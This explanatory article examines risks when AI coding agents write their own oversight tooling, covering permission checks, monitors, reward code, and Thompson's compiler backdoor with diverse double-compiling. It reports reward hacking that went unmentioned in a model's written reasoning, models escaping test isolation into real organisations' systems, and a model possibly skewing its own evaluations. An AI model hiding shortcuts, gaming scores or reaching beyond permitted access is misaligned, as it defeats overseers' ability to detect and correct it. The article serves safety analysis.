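# Risks of AI systems building their own development and deployment tooling

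## What it means for an AI system to build its own tooling

A coding agent is an AI system that can read, write and run computer code over many steps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the leading AI developers, now use coding agents to help write their own software, including the software they use to train, test, release and monitor AI models. Some of that software runs the coding agents themselves. Programmers have always written their own tools. The worry is that this software also contains the checks meant to catch mistakes, so a mistake in those checks can let others through.

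Experts disagree about the significance of the growing use of AI in AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, describes two views. Some observers take the trend as a sign that full automation is coming, with faster progress and less human ability to understand and control the result. Others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". One does not have to settle this disagreement to ask the narrower question of whether a given piece of AI-written tooling deserves trust.

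### A bug in the permission check

Suppose a company's coding agent has a permission check, a small program that scans each command before the agent runs it and blocks the command if it contains a forbidden word, such as the one that deletes files. Users complain that the check also blocks harmless commands whenever a file name contains that word. An engineer gives the complaint to the agent itself. The agent rewrites the check to look only at the first word of each line it is about to run, then runs the tests, which pass. The engineer skims the change and accepts it, and the complaints stop. But one line can hold several commands, so a line that lists some files and then deletes them now gets through because its first word is harmless.

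This invented example, in which nobody means any harm, contains all the parts that matter. The model is the trained network. Its weights, the numbers set in training, determine how it behaves. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A model alone only produces output, which the harness turns into commands that run. The permission check is part of both the harness and the deployment tooling, which is the software that runs a model for users and also includes isolation from other systems, logging and monitoring. The tests that passed are development tooling, the software that people use to train, test and review a model or its harness. Tooling counts as self-built when a model wrote most of it and the tooling trains, tests, runs or monitors that model or another of the same family.

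*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness. The agent's fix changes the harness from Σ to Σ′ but leaves θ unchanged. A safety test of the bare model would therefore give the same result as before, although the agent can now delete files that it could not delete yesterday. According to the paper, changes to the harness are typically faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. This makes the bad fix easier to undo, provided that somebody notices it.

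### How far self-building has gone

In the permission story, people pick the problem and decide whether the result goes in. Agents already do a good deal of work on their own harnesses under this kind of direction. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model it described as its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. Engineers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to adapt the harness for the new model and find bugs affecting users. During the launch, GPT‑5.3‑Codex adjusted the number of processors to match traffic.

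A smaller example in the same announcement bears more directly on trust. A researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to classify users' reactions and the progress of each task, ran them over all the session logs, and reported that users were happier and the agent got more done. It had therefore built the tool used to evaluate it. The stakes were low and the conclusion may well be right, but it matters a great deal who builds an evaluator, meaning the code and data that score a model. The announcement is also a product launch, and it gives no measure of how closely people checked any of this work.

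*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how Google's model worked unattended for 11 hours on the company's own framework for building and deploying agents. The run cut the time the framework needs to prepare a long session by about 40%. Engineers shipped two of the model's optimisations and rejected four others in review, even though the codebase has nearly 17,000 automated tests.

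An agent becomes self-modifying when its changes to its own harness take effect without a person approving each one. A program prompts the agent to improve its harness code, then runs the altered agent on a set of tasks. If the score rises, the program keeps the new version, which then proposes the next change. The program might keep a looser permission check under this rule, since an agent that is blocked less often may finish more tasks.

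A survey by Ren and colleagues traces the ambition to build self-improving AI through two earlier examples. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb, but its success depended heavily on a user who removed the unproductive ones. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the change raised its expected utility. Today's self-modifying agents usually rely on a test score instead of a proof. The survey covers methods that revise one part of an agent's harness, such as its instructions or memory, and methods that rewrite all of it. It describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems.

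Building a successor is a larger job than building tooling. It means producing a new model, including its weights, which requires choosing the research direction, designing and running the training, and evaluating the result. When AI systems do all of this to create more capable versions of themselves, it is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" and sketches futures that range from a stall to full autonomy.

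OpenAI's reports show how much of the job people still do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its research organisation was by then getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and decided whether to deploy a system, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. (An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, which is one more evaluator of the kind just described.)

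Agents have since needed less human help, but their success varies by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's later estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Agents working alone therefore do badly at this kind of deployment tooling, and a high average success rate across tasks is a poor guide to how well they do it.

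Agents are weaker still at inventing training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This result covers only one technique, so it may not hold for others.

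It is harder to tell whether all this is speeding up AI progress. The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

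Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, by contrast found no significant end-to-end acceleration at Google, with some components of the research automated and people still involved. Then in late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could do the whole job autonomously. Even an agent that only assists raises the question of trust, because it can write a faulty permission check.

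### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic has published the most precise figures. In May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when it released the coding agent Claude Code as a research preview. This figure counts lines merged to production, while the public estimates of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders also include scripts and experimental code. If anything, people typed less of the merged code than the 80% figure implies, because the company's attribution method has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include some that other programs generated automatically.

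In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Later that year he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. News articles reported the claim without the qualification. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research about seven months after the prediction, disputed the claim. Redwood put the share of merged lines nearer to 50% across the whole company, with about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every script that was at all useful, even one run once and thrown away, would bring the total closer to 90%.

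Redwood Research based its 50% estimate on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so the figure is an informed guess. Its complaint about the unit of counting was still sound, and it asked Anthropic to publish a number with a stated method. The later 80% figure comes with a stated method. The two figures are compatible, since the share could have risen steeply from about half of merged lines in the autumn of 2025 to more than 80% the following May.

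A line of code can count as written by Claude even when a person decided what it should do. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review much of the code instead of typing it.

The volume of code matters as well as AI's share of it. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase implies at least a doubling of researchers' effective output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. For oversight, the amount of code matters more than its value, because a person or a system has to read all of it.

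These averages don't show who wrote the permission check. A company that reports 80% could have people write all of its monitoring software by hand, or it could have left that software to the agents. Judging a particular tool requires a record of which model wrote it and who reviewed it.

### What erosion of oversight would look like

Oversight is people's ability to notice, understand, stop and undo what an AI system does. Erosion of oversight means a measurable loss in any of four things:

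1. The chance of catching a fault. One can plant known faults in a codebase and count how many the tests and reviewers find.
2. People's understanding of the system. The engineer who accepted the new permission check should be able to say which commands it lets through.
3. The independence of the checks. A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same faults as the first, and one can compare the overlap with what chance would give.
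4. The ability to undo changes. What counts is how long it takes to restore the old check, and whether the logs still show what the agent did in the meantime.

In each case, AI-built tooling is compared with the tooling that people would otherwise have written, which also has bugs. A loss in one area can also come with a gain in another, such as a better chance of catching faults. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed code change, and a retrospective analysis suggested that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. But Anthropic presents those bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so the result does not show how well Claude catches its own mistakes, and Claude now writes most of the code under review.

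Oversight could weaken in several ways. The simplest is an ordinary defect, such as a check that looks only at the first word of a line. The reviewing model may also share a blind spot with the writing model, so it tends to miss the same faults. Contamination occurs when a flaw enters an agent's harness during self-modification and then affects the agent's later work. An agent can also alter the checks themselves, for instance by loosening a test or a permission so that its task goes through. Finally, reviewers can have more to read than they can review well. This is a current concern at Anthropic, where human code review has already become a bottleneck.

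## Listing the tools that oversight depends on

When there is more code than anyone can review well, somebody has to choose what to read first. A list of the tools that oversight depends on, with a few facts about each, makes that choice easier.

It is easiest to build the list backwards from decisions. Someone approves a new version of the agent, lets a long run continue, or takes out a bad change. Ask what that person looked at, then which software produced it, then what that software took as its input. An engineer who approves a release because a test score went up is depending on the scoring code, on the log that supplied the agent's actions, and on whatever kept the agent away from the answers. Most of these trails lead to one of the following:

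- training and reward code, which runs the training and scores the model's attempts, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely
- evaluators of the finished model or agent
- code reviewers, whether people or models
- permission checks
- isolation from other systems
- logs, which record what the agent did
- monitors, which search the logs or watch live for dangerous behaviour
- release and rollback systems, which put a new version into use and restore the old one

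Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) provides a starting list in an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. The list includes after-the-fact monitoring, security for the weights, isolation during training and evaluation, classifiers that block actions, and reviews of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone checks before merging. Because the appendix is about watching and restraining agents at work, a full list also needs the reward code, the evaluators and the rollback tools.

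### What to record about each one

It is better to list a tool's author as a particular engineer, or a particular model and version, than as a category. The entry for review should also say how the review was done, because an engineer who only skimmed a new permission check has still, in a sense, reviewed it.

Which model runs in a component is a separate question from which model wrote it. For example, engineers can write a monitor by hand but use the agent's own model in it to judge what looks suspicious. Models are easy to mix up. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publication because the company had credited that model with a quotation from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6.

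The record should also describe how the component could fail while everything still looks normal. If a permission check crashes, the agent stops and people complain, but if it lets the wrong commands through, the agent seems to work better than before. Finally, the record should name the person who would notice such a failure and what they would see. "The tests would catch it" is an adequate answer only if someone has written a test for that fault. Often the failure would be caught by another tool on the list, not by a person.

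### An invented example

If the company from the permission-check story also trained the model in its agent, its list might look like this, with the most consequential component first.

| Rank | Component | Who wrote it | Who reviewed it | Model running in it | Silent failure | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action log | The agent | One engineer, skimming | None | Part of what the agent did is missing | Nobody, unless someone compares it with the operating system's own record |
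| 2 | Reward code | Engineers and the agent | Research team | An older model, as grader | Training builds a bad habit into the weights | Whoever reads the evaluator's results, if it tests for that habit |
| 3 | Monitor | Engineers | Security team | The agent's own model | A dangerous action raises no alarm | An engineer who happens to read the log |
| 4 | Evaluator | The agent | One engineer | None | A worse agent gets a better score | Users, some weeks after release |
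| 5 | Isolation | An outside contractor | Nobody at the company | None | A connection to the internet stays open | Security staff, if the monitor raises an alarm, or the owner of the system that the agent reaches |
| 6 | Permission check | The agent | One engineer, skimming | None | A forbidden command runs | Security staff, if the monitor raises an alarm, or a user who misses a file |
| 7 | Progress display | The agent | Nobody | None | Users see the wrong progress | Any user, within a day |

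The order comes mostly from the last column and depends on how many other components have faults that people would likely miss if the one in question failed. For the log, that number is three. If the log is incomplete, the monitor has nothing to raise an alarm about, so faults in the isolation and the permission check go unseen. Faults in the monitor are also likely to be missed, because the engineer who might have caught them would be reading the same log. The number is two for the monitor and one for the evaluator.

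The count understates the importance of the reward code, because faults in that code end up in the model's weights. The same model then runs in the monitor and writes most of the other tools, and the company may have to retrain it to remove a fault. Isolation and the permission check both score zero, but isolation ranks higher because its failure could lead to an intrusion into somebody else's system, which the company cannot undo. If the permission check fails, the company can restore deleted files from a backup.

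Ranking the components by direct damage would give a different order, with isolation at the top and the log near the bottom, because a log does not itself delete files. That order is sensible for deciding where to add a second barrier. It is less useful for judging oversight, because a harmful action that people could stop within an hour if they had a record of it can continue for months if it leaves no trace.

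The size of a bug doesn't determine its rank. Suppose the agent makes the same one-line mistake in two places, cutting text off after 80 characters. In the progress display, this clips long file names, and a user soon reports it. In the log, it clips long commands. The faulty permission check described earlier allows a command that lists some files and then deletes them. If the listing takes up the first 80 characters, the log omits the deletion. The monitor then raises no alarm, and an engineer who checks the log after a user asks where the files went won't find the deletion either.

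A rollback system would also need a row. A broken one doesn't hide other faults, but nobody finds out it is broken until they need it. The only useful entry under "who would notice" is therefore the person who last rehearsed a rollback.

### When the reward code is wrong

The clearest real case of faulty tooling damaging oversight involves reward code. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, or have another model read it, for signs that the model is about to cheat. Cheating here mostly means reward hacking, which is getting a high score by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers penalise reward hacking, but if the penalty also applies to the written reasoning, a model can avoid some of the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

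This happened by accident in a training run at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave it as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quoted the details from Google's longer safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong. The run was small and was not part of any production model. During the run, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who looked only at its written reasoning would have thought it was hacking less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

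Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and did not mention about 11 of them. If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves as well as to the features associated with them, the model took 126 by the end and did not mention about 46. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, a far smaller drop than the 61% fall in wording suggests.

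Google looked at a comparable run from after it had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, and there the talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than something else in training, had made such talk fade, although it rests on one comparison, and a full-scale run might behave differently. A team can count silent shortcuts only by checking the solutions, so one that had only the reasoning to go on would have missed them and recorded an improvement.

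Anthropic has made a similar mistake more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning), a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a passage quoted in the post's comments, Anthropic says the error was limited to tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. A separate, earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of training.

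Redwood estimates that it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that would catch most such errors before training. Someone could have read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of samples contain the reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. That person would also have needed to know that the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there, and Redwood suspects that Anthropic may not have made this clear to everyone.

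For an error in 0.01% of samples, the same check succeeds only about 1% of the time. Redwood also proposes an automatic test that could cover far more samples. The test changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score moves by more than its usual random variation.

Redwood speculates that the errors happened because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. None of this evidence suggests that AI-written code was the cause. But Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI systems, because current models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, and could miss a fault that nobody is checking for.

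The damage is also less certain than in Google's case. Redwood's author guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but that these accidents are not the main reason. Anthropic also did not rely heavily on written reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, so the errors barely weakened its argument. Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem, since OpenAI's models still describe openly how they intend to misbehave.

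### When the isolation is wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the review found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

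Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, and Anthropic's staff believed this too. When a component table lists isolation built by an outside partner, it should also name the person at the company who last tried to connect to the internet from inside it.

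The search for incidents also had a silent fault. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and had scanned roughly 141,000 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth incident, from January.

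Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but the filter excluded 98% of the transcripts, and a Claude model reviewed the rest for misconduct by Claude models.

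### When a model debugs its own tests

Anthropic has also disclosed a practice closer to self-built tooling. Its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure, according to the system card, the report on testing and safety that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. The company warned that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the tools that measure what it can do.

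Anthropic judged this risk to be low for Opus 4.6 because it believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. Both reasons concern deliberate sabotage, but a well-meaning model can also make a mistake in scoring code that distorts a result just as badly. The second reason may also be partly circular, if the tests for such goals ran on infrastructure that the model had helped to repair. It isn't wholly circular, because Anthropic also drew on outside testers, trial use of the model inside and outside the company, and techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

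A faulty test result could get through part of the review process before anyone questioned it. At Anthropic, specialist teams test the model and summarise their findings, another team criticises the summary, and the chief executive and the official in charge of the company's scaling policy decide which safeguards the model needs. People later in this process can question a strange number, but they would find it hard to spot a wrong but plausible one from a summary.

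Automated tests mattered less than usual, though, in judging whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model's scores had roughly reached the point where the tests could no longer rule this out, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could. A bug in the scoring code would have had limited influence on that decision.

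Anthropic's warning about the future is harder to dismiss. It wrote that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The engineer in the permission-check story did this. Accepting such a change to an evaluator affects every later decision that uses its scores.

The January incident weakens the argument behind the February judgement, which rested partly on having found nothing wrong with Opus 4.6. The incident involved an early version of the model, and nobody had identified it when the system card came out. It is not evidence that Opus 4.6 harmed its own tests, because an outside partner built the environment that failed. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that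 can't be solved within the permitted scope.

Anthropic said in the February card that it was developing mitigations. Its August risk report covers monitoring during training and evaluations, which might catch a model that deliberately tampered with its tests, but an accidental bug would look much like ordinary work. The report also includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment. Anyone drawing up the company's component table would now have to list Claude as part-author of the evaluators, reviewer of the code, and reviewer of the conclusions people draw from the results.

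## Choosing a starting point that can be trusted

In the invented company's table, each check depends on another, and the last one depends on the action log. Any chain of checks has to end at a component that people assume is correct because they have nothing else to check it with. Security engineers call this component the root of trust. In computer security, trusting something means assuming it is correct, and therefore being in trouble if it isn't, according to lecture notes from NYU (2025).

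When an agent builds its own tooling, the obvious starting points for trust are the model and the previous version of the harness, but those are the things in doubt. Programmers met this problem decades ago with compilers, which translate the source code that programmers write into the executable that a computer runs. People who check software mostly read the source and assume that the executable does the same thing. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed how this assumption can fail.

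### Thompson's hidden backdoor

The lecture begins with a programming puzzle: write a program that prints its own source code. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice, which avoids the seemingly impossible task of including a full copy of the program that also contains the copy. NYU's notes give an English version, *Print this followed by its quotation: "Print this followed by its quotation"*. Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line again. Such a program can also carry any amount of other code along with it.

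Thompson then turned to the C compiler, which was itself written in C, so each version was used to compile the next. His example was the vertical tab, which C programmers write as `\v`. Suppose the compiler does not support `\v` yet. A programmer looks up the character's number, 11, adds a line to the compiler's source that turns `\v` into 11, then compiles and installs the new compiler. Now the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler will turn that into 11. After that, the number is only in the executable, and each executable compiles it into the next. Thompson described this as close to a program that learns.

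Thompson then added a backdoor to the compiler. When it compiled the Unix login program, a new rule altered the translation so that login would accept either the user's real password or one Thompson had chosen. The source of login was unchanged, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the rule.

So Thompson added a second rule, which detected the compiler's own source and used the self-reproducing trick to insert both rules into the translation. After compiling and installing this version, Thompson could delete both rules from the source. The source code of both login and the compiler is then clean, but anyone who recompiles the compiler has to use the tampered executable, which produces another tampered executable.

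Thompson's attack took only 99 lines of code plus a 20-line script. He had kept the code, and *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) runs it in a simulator of 1970s Unix. Compiling the clean compiler source produced a 10,724-byte file with the clean compiler and a 12,918-byte file with the tampered one. In the 1970s, Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the tampered compiler, which then added the backdoor to their login program. According to Cox's reconstruction, the group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. They eventually broke the backdoor, but Thompson says they never found out what it was.

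Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out nearly all software and the processor it runs on. His demonstration supports the narrower claim that reading a program's source, however carefully, does not establish what the program does unless readers can trust the compiler. They still have to read the source, because even a trustworthy compiler will translate a backdoor written there.

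Thompson also suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. That was a reasonable fallback in a laboratory where the programmers knew one another, but it helps less when a model wrote the code and an engineer only skimmed it.

### Compiling twice

For a long time, the attack seemed impossible to defend against. In *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "Everyone knows that there's no defense", before introducing a paper by Wheeler that offered one (Schneier, 2006). *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* later set out the method in full, with a formal proof (Wheeler, 2009).

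Suppose `cc` is the suspect compiler, an executable, and `cc.c` is the source that it supposedly came from. A second compiler, `other`, handles the same language but comes from somebody else. Diverse double-compiling then goes like this:

| Step | Compiler that runs | Source it translates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | `cc` | `cc.c` | `cc-again` |
| First compilation | `other` | `cc.c` | `stage1` |
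| Second compilation | `stage1` | `cc.c` | `stage2` |

The preliminary check succeeds if `cc-again` is identical to `cc`. The real test is whether `stage2` is identical to `cc`, bit for bit.

If `cc` has not been tampered with, it and `stage1` should produce identical output, bit for bit, when each compiles `cc.c`. Their own machine instructions will be very different, because two compilers almost never choose the same instructions for a large program. But both are translations of `cc.c`, so they should follow the same rules for turning input into output.

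If `cc` contains Thompson's backdoor, it inserts the backdoor into `cc-again`, so the preliminary check still passes. But `cc` had no part in making `stage1`, so neither `stage1` nor `stage2` contains the backdoor. With the compiler that Cox ran, `cc` would be 12,918 bytes long and `stage2` should be 10,724.

(If an older version of the compiler produced `cc`, the first compilation uses the source of that older version, and the second uses `cc.c` as before.)

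Wheeler's proof that a match ties the executable to its source assumes, among other things, that builds are repeatable, so that the same compiler always gives the same output for the same input. When Cox compared two copies of the tampered compiler, they differed only because each executable stored the name of its source file, `ccevil.c` in one and `cc.c` in the other. The time of day, the current directory and the user's name cause similar differences. Wheeler found that even the preliminary check often fails, for instance because an organisation did not record everything that went into the original build.

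The method also assumes that `other` does not have the same backdoor. It can be slow, or even contain a backdoor of its own, as long as nothing in it affects these particular translations. It can be a tiny compiler that is impractical for daily work but has been checked thoroughly, or one with a mathematical proof of correctness. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in the same way, and then every further compiler that anyone uses to repeat the test.

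Finally, `other` has to support whatever features of the language `cc.c` uses, and the computer and the comparison program have to be honest too.

A match lets reviewers check the compiler by reading its source, which is much easier than reading the executable. It does not show that the compiler is harmless, because a backdoor written into `cc.c` itself would be in both files. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but the cause may be harmless, such as a stored file name. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted, and the method detected the corruption.

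Reproducible builds apply the same kind of comparison to software in general. Developers set up the build so that the same source, tools and settings always produce an identical file. Outsiders can then rebuild the program and compare their result with the published file, which would expose tampering on the developer's build machine. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, an implant rewrote a source file when the compiler started, so the published program no longer matched the stored source.

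Rebuilding software does not help if everyone uses the same corrupted tool, and that tool need not be a compiler. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, put a Thompson-style attack into `strip`, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished executables. They tampered with one copy, among the prebuilt programs used to build the Linux distribution NixOS. Each corrupted `strip` then infected the next, even though the source code for each was clean. In a complete graphical installer, 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that they could start from the command line carried the implant. The exception was the Firefox browser, whose build skips `strip`. The installer passed all its functional tests.

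Diverse double-compiling would miss this attack if both sides of the comparison used the same `strip`. An independent rebuild from the same prebuilt programs would also miss it, because it would reproduce the implant exactly. Wheeler's proof still holds, since it assumes that the surrounding software is trustworthy, but Malka and colleagues show how much software that assumption covers. Anyone using the method has to list every program that handles the executable before the build finishes, much as a company has to list the tools its oversight depends on.

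### Building up from a seed

A distribution needs a compiler to build its first compiler, so it has to begin with some prebuilt executables, known as its seed. The seed of NixOS contains about twenty programs, including a C compiler, and together they are far more machine code than anyone will read. The idea of bootstrappable builds is to shrink the seed until a person can inspect all of it, then build everything else from source in stages.

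In 2023, GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, described in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* a collection of more than 22,000 packages that starts from a 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips the comments and writes each pair of digits as one byte. Its own source is a file of this kind, with comments that explain the instructions. The source has only 714 digits, so a patient person could check the executable against it by eye, which is why GNU Guix is willing to count hex0 as source.

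From there hex0 builds a slightly more capable translator, which builds another, and several such steps produce a compiler for a small part of C. That compiler can build Mes, a simple interpreter and C compiler. Mes builds a compiler called TinyCC, which leads to an old version of GCC and then to newer ones. People can read the source at every stage.

GNU Guix described the limits of this achievement in the same announcement. The first steps still needed a prebuilt program of about 25 megabytes to run them, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. The method worked only on x86 processors, and the project had yet to deal with the Linux kernel. A small seed removes the places where a backdoor could survive without a trace in any source code, but people still have to read the source of 22,000 packages, any of which could contain a backdoor.

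The Go programming language gets some of the benefit with less work. As Cox explains, its compiler never has to compile itself, because each release builds with an earlier one. The chain goes back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was a C program, and anyone can start there and repeat the sequence. The C compiler still has to be trusted, but there are several to compare.

### Where a coding agent differs from a compiler

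Like a compiler, a coding agent turns a description of a program into a program, and an agent that rewrites its own harness is much like a compiler compiling itself. The agent's work is easier to check in one respect, because it normally produces source code. Thompson's backdoor stayed hidden because it was in machine code, which hardly anyone reads. The engineer who accepted the faulty permission check could have read it in plain text. With agents, the problem is more often that there is too much code to read.

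People can also read the harness, but they cannot read the weights in the same way. Nobody can look through billions of numbers and find the rule for permission checks. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a model, but they cannot inspect the weights and certify that a particular unwanted behavior is absent. The training data and training code are the closest thing to a model's source code, but people learn much less about what the model will do from reading them than they learn about the compiler `cc` from reading `cc.c`.

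Perhaps the best comparison is the vertical tab, whose character code, 11, was in the compiler's executable but nowhere in its source. Almost everything a model draws on when it writes code is likewise in its weights and not in its source code. There is also no known seed of a few hundred bytes, like hex0, from which someone could build a model's weights in steps that a person can follow.

Exact comparison fails too. An agent asked twice for the same permission check will usually write two different programs, because models normally generate text partly at random. The preliminary check in Wheeler's method would therefore fail before a second model was involved. Removing the randomness would solve only part of the problem. `cc` and `stage1` have to agree because the source `cc.c` determines what any correct translation of it must do. But many different programs would satisfy a request such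 as "stop blocking harmless commands", and they would not all block the same commands.

People can instead compare how two versions of a tool behave. They could have models from two companies each write the permission check, run both versions on ten thousand command lines, and review every line on which the versions disagree. If one version checks only the first word of a line and the other checks every command on it, they will disagree about a line that lists some files and then deletes them. If both check only the first word, they will agree and the comparison will miss the fault.

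Repairs to the harness may not last either. Suppose an engineer fixes the permission check by hand. A few weeks later, the agent tidies the file or writes a similar check for another product, and the new check again looks only at the first word. The mistake comes from the model's weights, so fixing the harness doesn't remove its cause. Unlike Thompson's compiler, which reinserted its backdoor every time, a model would repeat its mistake only sometimes, but agents rewrite code often. If the model made the mistake in 5% of rewrites, independently each time, the chance of it happening at least once in 20 rewrites would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

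A flaw can also persist in the harness itself. Roesner and Kohno found this when they applied Thompson's question to self-modifying agents in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026). Whoever repairs a fault should therefore leave something that does not depend on the model, such as a test that tries the offending line.

The compiler methods still work unchanged for one part of the problem. Once people have approved a monitor's source code, a reproducible build lets them confirm on a separate machine that the running monitor came from that code. This is worth doing wherever an agent can reach the machine that builds the software, but it doesn't show whether the approved code was good.

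### Accidents instead of attacks

In his lecture, Thompson called a compiler's accidental mistranslation of a program a "bug" and a deliberate one a "Trojan horse". He described sabotage, whereas most faults in AI-written tooling are probably accidents, so his argument might seem to have little to do with them.

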